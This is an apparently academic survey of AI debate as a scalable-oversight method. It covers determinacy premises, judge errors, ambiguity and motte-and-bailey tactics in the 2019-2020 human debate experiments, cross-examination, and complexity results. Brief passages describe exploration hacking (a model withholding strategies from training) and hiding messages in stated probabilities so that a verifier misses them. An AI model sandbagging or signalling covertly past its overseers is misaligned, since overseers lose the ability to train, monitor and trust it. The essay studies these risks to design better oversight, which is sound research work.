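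The difference returns if the debaters speak simultaneously, as in the matching game, or if they are limited to strategies that a computer can run in reasonable time. According to Li and colleagues, prover-estimator debate (the protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*) gives only the weaker guarantee when Alice is dishonest. Their own protocol gives the stronger one, which they expect to make training much more stable.

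### From a winning strategy to honest answers

Irving and colleagues hope that debaters trained to win will give honest answers. The argument for this needs at least four premises:

1. One side has a winning strategy.
2. The judge correctly decides the claim with which the debate ends.
3. The honest side has a refutation for every lie, and the rules allow enough statements to complete it.
4. Training produces debaters that play nearly optimally.

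If all four premises hold, a debater that gives a false answer is refuted by its opponent, the judge upholds the refutation, and the debater loses, so training favours true answers. The formal conditions, together with a limited length and a fixed verdict, support only the premise that a winning strategy exists. Each of the other three premises can fail in a debate that meets every formal condition.

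Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate believes that 9 is prime but makes no other mistake. The game is still determined, but Alice now wins by claiming seven primes, because she can place her false counts so that disputing them leads to 9. If she claims six, the true answer, she loses, because Bob disputes her counts for 8 to 15, then 8 to 11, then 8 to 9, and finally her correct claim that 9 is not prime. The judge's error about one of 16 numbers reverses the result. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore requires stability, meaning that small errors in the inputs must not change the outcome, but it does not supply evidence that debate meets this requirement.

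A false claim can lack a refutation even if the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and the judge's verdict can depend only on what they say. The debate is determined, but the same side can win however the coin landed. The safety case sketch raises the less artificial worry that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, so the honest side might have no step-by-step argument for them. According to the sketch, this is especially likely in AI research, where much depends on taste and judgement.

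*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) presents a simple model in which the outcome depends on whether the truth is easier to support. The debaters know which of two answers is true, and they choose their answers in turn. If the answers differ, both debaters present evidence over many rounds. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports if that answer is false, and 1 + λ if it is true. The judge then picks the answer with the higher score. If both debaters choose the same answer, the judge accepts it without a debate, and each debater has an even chance of being selected as the winner.

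Suppose λ is negative, so the lie has slightly better evidence. If the first debater tells the truth, the second can lie and win for certain. If the first lies, the second would lose by telling the truth, so it lies too and has an even chance of winning. The first debater therefore lies, because it has no chance of winning if it tells the truth. The judge sees two experts agree on a false answer, even if both slightly prefer him to be right. If λ is positive, the same reasoning leads both to tell the truth, even if they slightly prefer him to be wrong.

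The model is very simple, and its judge ignores that the debaters select their evidence. In both cases, the rules are the same and working backwards solves the game. The sign of λ plays the role of Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A proof that a winning strategy exists does not show that a debater will learn it in training. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge to optimal play. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The safety case sketch adds the risk of exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying some successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them, and says no reliable safeguard against this exists yet. Its evidence that training can find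 an equilibrium in reasonable time comes from games small enough to write out in a table, and it calls this evidence weak.

Nearly optimal play may also be insufficient. In the prime-counting debate, a single wrong choice by Bob leaves Alice defending a true claim, and she can win by telling the truth from then on. If Alice always makes exactly one of the two halves false and Bob picks it 90% of the time, he refutes a false claim in about 66% of debates with four rounds, but in only about 0.1% of debates with 64. Finding the false half may itself take a lot of computation.

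Perfect play does not make both debaters honest. If Alice's answer is true and she plays perfectly, Bob loses whatever he says, so he has no reason to prefer honest statements. If Alice plays imperfectly, he may have a reason to mislead. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. They suggest having the judge award a score between −1 and 1, so that a gamble that lowers the average score no longer benefits the debater. They also point out that neither debater has to lie, because both may give the same answer at the start.

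Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, the winning debater may still be free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They study the 2023 protocol, whose verifier tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities (below 1/600 in the least sensitive case). If the true probability is 0.75, Alice could state 0.751 to convey one hidden message or 0.749 to convey another, with almost no effect on her chance of winning.

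Holland and colleagues show that such a signal can reveal very little in each round, while the total it reveals grows in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent check for a consistent bias over several rounds. This leaves less room for hidden messages but makes more work for the verifier.

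## Sentences as moves

In the game with four complete plays, Alice chooses between x1 and x2, and anyone can list everything that might happen. Game semantics starts from such a list, a rule for which moves are legal at each position, and a way to tell whether two moves are the same. When debaters can use any sentence as a move, the list is too long to write out, and people may disagree about which moves are legal and whether two moves are the same.

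### The number of possible statements

A debater with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can make 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different statements of 100 tokens each. A debate of six such statements has about 10²⁸¹⁹ possible transcripts. Most of the statements are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible statements.

The length limit keeps the game finite, so one side still has a winning strategy if the other requirements for determinacy hold. Finding out which side by backward induction is impractical, because the method begins by labelling every complete transcript. A computer that labelled a billion billion transcripts per second would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ since the universe began.

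*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with an oracle, a black box that finds a player's best action. This is different from the oracle that answers as a human judge would. The paper models a language game as a table with a row for each sentence Alice might say and a column for each sentence Bob might say. Each entry gives Alice's reward, between 0 and 1, and the two players play this game many times.

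After T rounds, Alice's external regret is the reward she would have earned by always using the best single sentence, minus what she actually earned. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round approaches zero, their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium.

A "pure" oracle takes everything Bob has said so far and returns the sentence that would have done best against it. Relying on this oracle can fail badly in the matching game, where Alice wins if she says the same word as Bob. The oracle tells her to say whichever word he has used more often, or "yes" if there is a tie. Bob can predict this and say the opposite, so he wins every round of a 100-round game. Alice would have won 50 rounds by always saying "yes", so her regret is 50.

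A "smooth" oracle adds a random amount to each sentence's total before picking the highest, which makes Alice harder to predict when the totals are close. With this oracle, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, a method from 2005, keeps expected regret over T rounds to the order of √(T ln N), where N is the number of sentences. For N = 10⁴⁷⁰, ln N is only about 1,080, so average regret falls to 0.1 after about 108,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. With a pure oracle, the best possible guarantee for an efficient method is on the order of √N, or 10²³⁵, which is useless for any number of rounds that could be played.

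Chen and colleagues add a method that also limits internal regret, which is how much more reward a player would have earned by replacing one particular sentence with another every time they used it. This matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum. In a large game, low internal regret means little on its own, because a player who picks sentences completely at random almost never repeats one and so would gain little from replacing it.

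Taking the logarithm makes the number of sentences manageable, but not the number of strategies. If Alice has N openings and Bob has N replies to each, he has Nᴺ strategies, because he must choose a reply for every opening. With N = 2, these are his four strategies in the earlier example. The logarithm of Nᴺ is N ln N, which is still astronomically large. The guarantee is therefore more useful when players choose sentences without hearing each other than when they reply.

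The method also counts each call to the oracle as one unit of time, however hard the best sentence is to find. In practice, a debater can approximate the oracle by sampling several statements and keeping the best, as in the debates of Gould and colleagues. The size of the move set then matters less than how often the model produces a good statement. If one sample in 100 contains the decisive refutation, eight samples will include it about 8% of the time, and 300 samples about 95% of the time. If only one sample in a billion contains it, the debater will almost certainly miss it.

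### An experiment with noisy debaters

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in debates between language models. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions about long texts that only the debaters could read. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, in statements of up to 500 characters. After each round, the judge gave feedback and a probability for each answer, then either voted or continued the debate, up to a maximum of five rounds.

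In the control condition, all the models used greedy decoding. In a second condition, each debater saw the judge's probabilities with a random error added (standard deviation 0.2). In a third, the debaters sampled their statements at temperature 0.8. A fourth combined the two kinds of noise.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in every noisy condition than in the control, and most often in the combined one. The increase in the combined condition was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045, one-tailed). If noise had no effect, three independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. The judge also nearly always continued the debate, and its probabilities diverged clearly only in the last round, when it received a reminder to decide.

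The theorem does not explain the improvement, because it is about players who learn over many rounds. With ln N above 1,000, it guarantees nothing after five rounds. Backward induction also showed that a debater who hears every earlier statement does not need to be unpredictable. Noise may have helped by leading the debaters to try different arguments on an undecided judge.

### Who decides what is legal

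Chen and colleagues analyse a special case in which a few sentences always earn the full reward and all others earn almost nothing. Their method then learns to use almost only the winning sentences. They compare this to debate, where only relevant sentences can earn a reward. Such a debate needs no rule against irrelevance as long as the judge recognises irrelevant sentences.

Formal models of dialogue usually have separate rules for what a player may say and who wins. Prakken, a researcher on argumentation and law, describes a protocol that specifies the allowed moves at each point and rules that define the outcome. Fan and Toni, in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, use "legal-move functions" and "outcome functions" for these two purposes. In AI debate, the judge may have to decide both which moves are allowed and who wins, and the timing of these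 decisions matters.

Suppose he may exclude irrelevant statements, and the holiday debate begins like this:

1. Alice proposes Alaska.
2. Bob proposes Bali.
3. Alice says, "The hotel in Bali has no lift."
4. Bob says, "Nobody asked about lifts."
5. Alice says, "The traveller uses a wheelchair."

A strict judge would call the remark about the lift irrelevant after the third statement but decisive after the fifth. His set of legal transcripts therefore contains the five-statement play but not its first three statements, so it is not prefix-closed. One could make it prefix-closed by counting a statement as legal if some later statement would make it relevant. But then nobody could check whether a statement was legal when it was made, and the rule would exclude very little, since a speaker can eventually connect almost any remark to the question.

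Receptivity has a similar problem. In the game with four complete plays, the set {empty, q, q x2, q x2 y1} is not receptive only because it leaves out y2. Suppose Bob says y2 and the judge rules at the end that it was off topic. If y2 was never a legal reply to x2, the same set is receptive, and x2 is a winning statement. The judge has changed the game after the debaters played it, and Bob might have chosen a different refutation if he had known y2 would be ruled off topic.

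A referee who rules on each statement before the next turn avoids both problems, as long as the rulings depend only on the transcript so far. Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* adds a neutral third party to models of legal dispute to describe the adjudicator's role more realistically. But a referee must understand every statement well enough to rule on it, and if the referee wrongly excludes a true refutation, the honest side may have no other reply. If rulings on the same statement can vary, the legal moves at a position also depend on chance.

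The simplest alternative is to make every statement within the length limit legal and let the judge punish bad ones in his verdict, as in Aryan's verdict games. All initial parts of a debate are then legal too. A language model easily satisfies receptivity because it can continue any text. But a winning strategy must beat all 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies, including invented quotations, threats to the judge and a forged notice that Alice has conceded. Whether it can depends on how the judge reacts to them.

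### When two sentences are the same move

Whether a debater is deterministic depends on which replies count as the same move. If every change of wording makes a new move, hardly any debater that samples its replies is deterministic. If statements with the same meaning count as one move, a debater could vary its wording and still be deterministic.

Even this standard is strict. Ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, so a debater has some chance of making a completely different point. If it makes its usual point 95% of the time at each of six turns, all six statements make the usual points in about 74% of debates, compared with 0.2% for identical wording in the earlier example. The points would be deterministic only if the decoder excluded every token that could lead to a different one.

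If paraphrases count as one move, then replacing a statement with a paraphrase must also leave the legal replies and the winner unchanged.

*Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts* (Asher, Paul and Venant, 2016), a formal theory of conversations between people with opposed interests, quotes a medical malpractice case that shows how this can fail. A lawyer asks a witness to confirm that a surgeon "tore apart" a nerve, and the witness answers, "Correct." After an objection, the witness says instead that there was "a division of that nerve" and doubts that he would use the lawyer's words. Both descriptions refer to the same injury, but Asher and colleagues consider agreeing to the first a mistake.

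Suppose Alice defends the surgeon in a debate and has to describe the injury. The judge rules for her if she says "division" and for Bob if she says "tore apart". If these count as two moves, an Alice who samples between them isn't deterministic, but she has a winning strategy, which is to always say "division". If they count as one move, Alice is deterministic, but the verdict on the same play now varies with her wording. The proof that one side can always win then no longer applies, because it requires each complete play to have one fixed winner. Alice's winning strategy also can't be represented in the game, because choosing between the two wordings is no longer a move.

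The sentences are arguably not true paraphrases, because "tore apart" suggests violence. One could instead count two statements as the same move only if swapping them never changes the verdict, whatever the debaters say before or after. Equivalent plays would then always get the same verdict, but nobody could test the swap in every possible debate. Which statements count as the same would also depend on the judge. If a judge never notices the difference between "causes" and "is associated with", statements that differ only in this way would count as one move, although one could be true and the other false.

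A measure of similarity does not solve the problem either. If A is the same move as B and B is the same move as C, then A must be the same move as C, but similarity between paraphrases does not follow this rule. "Almost certainly" is close to "very probably", which is close to "probably", which is close to "more likely than not". If each neighbouring pair counts as one move, then "almost certainly" and "more likely than not" must also count as the same move.

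### Dialogical logic

Other fields avoid these difficulties by restricting what the players may say. Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed dialogical logic, in which a Proponent defends a statement against an Opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) describes one set of rules for challenging and defending each logical word, and another for how the dialogue as a whole proceeds. For example, a player who challenges "A and B" chooses one half, and the other player must state it. To challenge "if A, then B", a player states A, and the other defends by stating B.

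Two further rules matter most here. The Proponent may make an elementary statement, one without logical words, only if the Opponent has already made it. A player who has no legal move left on his turn loses. The following play shows both rules at work:

1. The Proponent states, "If it is cold and dark, then it is cold."
2. The Opponent challenges this by stating, "It is cold and dark."
3. The Proponent cannot yet say "It is cold", so he asks for the first half of the Opponent's statement.
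4. The Opponent has to say, "It is cold."
5. The Proponent repeats, "It is cold." The Opponent has no move left and loses.

Nobody has to judge whether it is cold or whether a remark is relevant. Each player also chooses at the start how often he may repeat a challenge. This keeps every play finite, and one side always has a winning strategy.

A proof is a strategy that wins against every challenge, so winning a single play is not enough. Suppose the Proponent states, "It is cold, and if it is cold, then it is cold." He wins if the Opponent asks for the second half, but loses if the Opponent asks for the first, because he may not say "It is cold" on his own authority. Walter Felscher showed in 1985 that the Proponent has a strategy that always wins exactly when the statement has a proof in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" as a general law. Nicolas Clerbout later proved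 the corresponding result for classical logic, which does accept it.

The classical and intuitionistic games have the same rules for "or" and "not" but differ in a rule about turns. Suppose the Proponent states, "It is cold or it is not cold", and the Opponent asks which. The Proponent must answer "It is not cold", because he can't say "It is cold" until the Opponent has. The Opponent replies, "It is cold." Under the intuitionistic rules, a player may answer only the latest open challenge, so the Proponent has no move left and loses. Under the classical rules, he can return to the earlier question and answer "It is cold", which is now allowed, so he wins.

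Designers of AI debate face a similar choice when they decide whether debaters may revise what they said. Coquand gives an example in which one player claims that a function f has a smallest value and may change her example after each refutation. Suppose that f takes the values 10, 8, 3, 27 and 0 at the numbers 0 to 4, and that she eventually offers 3. If her opponent answers with 27, she wins with a wrong example, since 0 is smaller. Her strategy still proves that a smallest value exists. A judge who wanted to know the smallest value would have to hold her to her first answer, as in the holiday debate.

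Dialogical logic achieves its exactness by leaving out the facts that most debates are about. If Alice were the Proponent in the holiday debate, she couldn't object that the passport will arrive too late unless Bob had already said so. Critics have long complained that such dialogues are too formal and have no real content. Newer versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls material dialogues, let the Opponent challenge elementary statements and require the Proponent to give grounds for them. In AI debate, the judge would still have to decide whether those grounds are good enough.

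Even with exact rules, no program can determine in every case whether the Proponent has a winning strategy, because no general procedure can decide, for every statement with "all" and "some", whether it is logically valid.

### Persuasion dialogues with reply rules

Researchers on multi-agent systems wanted software agents to argue about factual matters without choosing among too many possible utterances. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, separate the topic of an utterance from a "wrapper" that shows what the speaker is doing with it, such as asserting, questioning or retracting. The rules govern the wrappers, specifying how a dialogue begins and ends, who may speak when, which wrappers may follow which, and what a speaker is committed to after each utterance.

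McBurney and Parsons distinguish these games from those of game theory, because dialogue games have no payoffs and sometimes no winner, and from the abstract games used in semantics, which lack their detailed rules. Persuasion dialogues are the kind closest to debate. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) describes them as dialogues in which participants try to resolve a difference of opinion, each hoping to win the others over. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) presents an earlier framework in which every move must attack an earlier move by the other side or surrender to it. This rule defines "reply" exactly while still letting players answer moves other than the latest.

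*A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014) contains a game small enough to examine completely. A protagonist defends a claim with one argument. The antagonist may accept the argument, challenge its premise, or challenge the step from the premise to the claim. If the antagonist challenges the premise, the protagonist may check whether it is on a list that both players accept. If the antagonist challenges the step, an external method tests whether it is logically sound. The protagonist may also retract the argument.

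If the argument would pass both tests, the rules allow only nine complete plays, the longest with seven moves, and the protagonist can always win by never retracting. If the argument would fail either test, the antagonist can win by making the right challenge.

The game is this short because nobody may make exactly the same move twice. Without that rule, the antagonist could challenge the premise, then the step, then the premise again, and so on forever. In free language, the antagonist could easily evade the rule by rewording an old challenge. A rule against circular arguments can be evaded in a similar way even in the formal version. It forbids players to support a claim with itself, but "p and p" is a different formula from p, so the protagonist could offer it as an argument for p. Only a challenge to the premise would expose the circularity.

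These systems could still help a judge. Many record each player's commitments in a public list, and the rules can forbid a speaker from denying an earlier assertion without first retracting it. With such a list, even an innocent Alice could point out that Bob's objection about swimmers in Alaska conflicts with his earlier one about the cold.

Free sentences are hard to turn into labelled moves. "Many people visit Bali in February" could attack the claim that Bali is unpleasant then, or support the claim that it is overcrowded. If the debaters label their own statements, a dishonest one can label an evasion as a reply. If a model labels them, its mistakes become part of the rules. If the debaters may use only a fixed set of premises, the labels are reliable, but debaters can't use what they know unless it is on the list. AI debate would then lose much of its purpose, which is to tell the judge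 things he doesn't know.

### Conversations before a jury

Asher and colleagues give the players much more freedom. In their message exchange games, two players take turns forever, and each may say anything of finite length on their turn. The winner depends on the whole infinite conversation. It also depends on who said what, because a prosecutor's claim that a witness had no Swiss bank account differs from the witness saying so himself.

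A Jury scores the conversation but does not take part in it. It expects each statement to connect with something said earlier, to respond to the other player's last turn, and to be consistent with what the speaker has already said. If one player says that a man fell off a bridge, the reply "It was a woman, and she was pushed" is a coherent attack. "No, John is a basketball player" is also a legal reply, but the Jury counts it against the speaker. A player must also answer the opponent's attacks and may not repeat the same move on three or more turns in a row.

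In one version, a coherent and responsive turn earns two points, which the Jury multiplies by the player's credibility, a number between 0 and 1. Each successful attack lowers the target's credibility. To win, a player needs a long-run average score above one half. Counting only the player's own turns, a player who is always coherent, responsive and consistent therefore needs a credibility above one quarter. If credibility starts at 0.8 and each successful attack halves it, two successful attacks reduce it to 0.2 and the player loses. A single contradiction reduces all the player's later scores to zero.

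Asher and colleagues make the game infinite because a player can safely dodge a question on a known last turn, when no follow-up is possible. The opponent foresees this and has less reason to cooperate on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. They illustrate the value of follow-up questions with a 2008 press conference where reporters asked whether someone had bought suits for a senator. His spokesman replied that the senator had reported every gift he had ever received, and kept repeating this when pressed. The reporters could not have exposed the evasion with only one question and one follow-up.

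AI debates have a last turn, so they can't adopt these rules unchanged. Suppose Bob speaks last and Alice must answer every attack. Bob can then win any debate by ending with a coherent attack, even a false one, because Alice has no turn left to answer it. To prevent this, the judge would have to ignore the final attack or assess it himself. The long-run average doesn't work either, since the first six scores have no effect on the average of an infinite sequence.

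The Jury is also idealised. Asher and colleagues describe it as unbiased and competent in the players' language, and they may give it unlimited power to work out what statements imply. A human judge in AI debate lacks this power, and debate is partly meant to make up for that.

A finite transcript can show whether players have achieved some of their goals in these games, but not others. If a job candidate wins by mentioning an important theorem she has proved, the Jury knows she has won as soon as she mentions it. Asher and colleagues contrast this with Bill Clinton's aim in the 1992 presidential campaign of repeatedly bringing the debate back to the economy. After any finite number of speeches, a listener can count how often he has done so, but can't know whether he will do it again.

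## Ambiguous and shifting claims

A debater can escape a refutation by changing what an earlier sentence meant. Suppose the holiday debate takes this course:

1. Alice says, "There is a direct flight to Alaska, so the traveller will arrive before dinner."
2. Bob says, "There is no direct flight. The plane stops in Seattle."
3. Alice says, "'Direct' means that the traveller stays on the same plane, and he does."

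The plane waits in Seattle for four hours and lands late in the evening. Alice argues first that a direct flight exists, and second that a direct flight arrives before dinner. Only the first claim is true if "direct" means "without changing planes", and only the second is true if it means "non-stop". Bob refuted the non-stop reading, so Alice adopted the other one. If he had disputed the arrival time instead, she would have said that "direct" means "non-stop" and that a non-stop flight takes only five hours.

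Either way, the transcript is a legal play in which the debaters alternate, and Alice may be fully deterministic. Her sentence stays the same, but the claim in dispute changes after Bob attacks it. Two plays in her strategy contradict each other, and the judge sees only one of them.

In a debate this simple, Bob can reply that Alice's new meaning leaves the arrival time unsupported. That reply is harder to make if he has few words left, if the judge doesn't know the term, or if the rules confine the rest of the debate to the part he chose to dispute.

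### The human debates of 2019 and 2020

A team at OpenAI ran into this problem when it had people debate each other in place of AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's work from the second half of 2019. The team wanted rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson would reward lazy and incorrect answers, and the team expected that training an AI system this way would do the same.

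One debater was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

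Online crowd workers judged the first debates, in which debaters freely exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. The team then switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or called them too vague to answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied because it had frozen unevenly. The dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question, which gained time and changed the subject. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and made only true claims within that framework. The honest side did worse when it spent the debate attacking such an argument instead of presenting its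 own.

Barnes and colleagues responded with a stricter format:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both then object to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which.
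5. When the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

This format made it harder for the dishonest side to evade, but made ambiguity more useful to it. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The dishonest side used whichever meaning suited the part of its argument under attack.

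The honest side could try to explain the switch, but this did not work reliably within the character limit. The judge also could not rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously, because honest debaters inevitably do so too. Barnes and colleagues compare the tactic to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

By the end of 2020, the project had made several further changes, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list along with the problems behind them:

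| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| True claims together suggest something false | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| It is unclear what would make a claim true | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next subject costs part of the debater's score |
| A claim is only probably true | Debaters give probabilities, and accurate ones score better |
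| The original question is unclear | A "question-definer" who does not see the debate explains it |

The change to scoring matters because a simple vote can reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest figure looks better in the 98% of cases where the claim is true. A logarithmic score instead gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. The honest debater then averages −0.098 and the dishonest one −0.184, because the dishonest debater's large losses when the claim is false outweigh the small gains when it is true.

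The team also screened its judges. They had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

### Questioning a copy

The remedy for ambiguity was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. In the debate about the flight, it works like this:

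1. Alice presents her argument, and the protocol saves a copy of her at that moment.
2. Before choosing which part to dispute, Bob asks the copy, "Can a direct flight stop on the way?"
3. The copy answers without knowing what Bob will dispute.
4. If it says yes, Bob disputes the arrival time. If it says no, he disputes the existence of the flight.
5. If Alice later uses the other meaning, Bob quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

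In the 2019 rules, a question and its answer may each be up to 200 characters long. Questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the exchanges that a debater quotes. A debater may repeat a question about ten times and choose which answer to show.

Without a copy, Alice effectively plays the matching game and moves second:

| | Bob disputes the flight | Bob disputes the arrival time |
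|---|---|---|
| "Direct" means "without changing planes" | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| "Direct" means "non-stop" | Bob wins | Alice wins |

Each of Bob's two objections fails against some meaning of Alice's claim, but no single meaning survives both, so Alice wins only if she can choose the meaning after Bob objects. An honest argument has a meaning that survives both objections, so its speaker can commit to that meaning early without any disadvantage.

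Alice's copy could try to avoid a commitment by answering at random. If it says yes 70% of the time, Bob has about a 97% chance of getting both answers in ten questions, and he can show the judge the contradiction. The copy could also refuse to answer or say that the question is badly framed. Bob can then rephrase the question, and if the copy still evades it, he can quote the evasion when Alice relies on the claim.

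Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest side claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The second claim is true if "between" includes 5, but then the total includes 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the claim is false. Under cross-examination, the dishonest side says that "between" excludes 5, so the honest side disputes the count for that interval.

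They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give examples rather than measured accuracy. People also can't be copied, so one substitute is to let a debater who receives an unexpected answer go back to the statement in question and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

Another substitute uses teams of two. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her teammate reads the debate only up to her original statement and answers the same question she did. Bob's teammate reads both answers and tries to guess which came from Alice's teammate. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. A reader of the write-up pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a debater who expects to win only 30% of the time should always challenge, even against an honest opponent.

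### Consistency across positions

Alice can be deterministic and still shift her meaning if she always says "without changing planes" after Bob disputes the flight and "non-stop" after he disputes the arrival time. Determinism only requires a debater to give the same reply each time she is at the same position, while cross-examination compares her answers to the same question at different positions.

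Innocence comes closer. It requires a player's reply to depend only on that player's view. Suppose Bob disputes one part of the argument, hears Alice's defence, and then asks what "direct" meant in her opening statement. His question points back to that statement, so Harmer's rule drops the dispute and the defence from her view. If Alice is innocent and deterministic, she must then give the same answer whichever part Bob disputed.

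Cross-examination restricts the copy's answers in a similar way, but Alice can still use the whole transcript elsewhere. The copy's information also differs slightly from Harmer's view, because the copy has read everything up to the statement, while the view may leave out parts of that too.

The restriction is easy to impose on language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* suggests running several copies of a model, or querying the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. Its verifier can question the copies as well as the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version that erases the opponent's memory and penalises contradictions, so that debaters no longer benefit from lies that depend on the course of the debate.

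### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP, and researchers believe, but have not proved, that NEXP is larger.

Barnes and colleagues explain the difference with a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose memory is too large to write into the transcript. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about its final state. In the halving debate for PSPACE problems, she would state the exact contents of the memory halfway through, but here she can only describe them. After two rounds, the debaters have only descriptions of the memory at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Huge numbers of exact middle states may fit each half, even though none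 fits both. Whichever half Bob disputes, Alice can choose a middle state that makes that half correct.

Cross-examination takes away this freedom:

1. Bob can ask copies of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, for any single bit of the memory at any step.
2. If the copies answer consistently, their answers fix one complete history of the computation, although nobody writes it down.
3. Alice's claim is false, so this history contains a wrong step. Bob repeatedly disputes a half that contains one, until a single step remains.
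4. The step involves only a few bits, which the judge can check. If Alice now gives a different value for one of them, Bob quotes the copies.

The result assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge who can reliably do any polynomial-time calculation, and copies that cannot communicate. The argument also assumes that Bob knows how Alice's copies would answer, because both debaters are copies of the same model. A reader objected that two copies may know different things if each spends its effort on its own side. According to a reply, the debaters are meant to share activations as well as weights, much as Irving and colleagues had suggested.

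Separating the copies makes the problem harder for a liar because the copies share a goal but must act on different information. *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) reports an earlier result that, for teams of this kind in general, deciding whether a strategy with a positive expected reward exists is among the hardest problems in NEXP. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "cross-examination" for their protocol in which Bob points to an error in Alice's written calculation. That protocol has no isolated copies, and the problems it can decide are still essentially those in PSPACE.

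*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains that if a method reaches a class in this sense, a person could trust the answer of a model known to be optimal but could not necessarily verify it. One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on such problems, so the result does not establish that any real system is safe. Another replied that results about optimal play can still increase trust in a training method, even if actual models do not play optimally.

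The gain largely disappears with realistic debaters. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can compute only for polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, which have polynomial-length proofs that a randomised polynomial-time judge can check. Bob may be unable to find the wrong step even when Alice's copies are perfectly consistent. This is the obfuscated-argument problem, discovered in the same project.

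Cross-examination can still reduce the judge's work in that setting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice writes out a full T-step calculation and Bob points to a supposed error. With cross-examination, the judge's time grows with the logarithm of T and the length of a single question to the human oracle. Without it, the time also grows with the amount of memory the calculation uses.

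### Commitments made in advance

A simpler remedy is to make debaters commit to their claims before the debate begins. In the MNIST experiment, the honest side won more often when the liar had to commit to a label in advance. Alice could likewise define "direct flight" in her opening statement.

A reader of *Debate update* proposed having both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge understands. Each debater would read the other's text and could quote short passages from it during the debate. According to a reply, this works and is close to how debate might run in practice, but only if the arguments are short enough to write down. The proposal's theoretical reach is therefore the complexity class MA.

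Cross-examination avoids this limit because the copy answers only the questions that Bob asks. A written definition can also introduce new ambiguities. If Alice defines a direct flight as one "without interruption", Bob needs to know whether a stop in Seattle is an interruption. He can ask a saved copy, but a definition written in advance may not cover this case.

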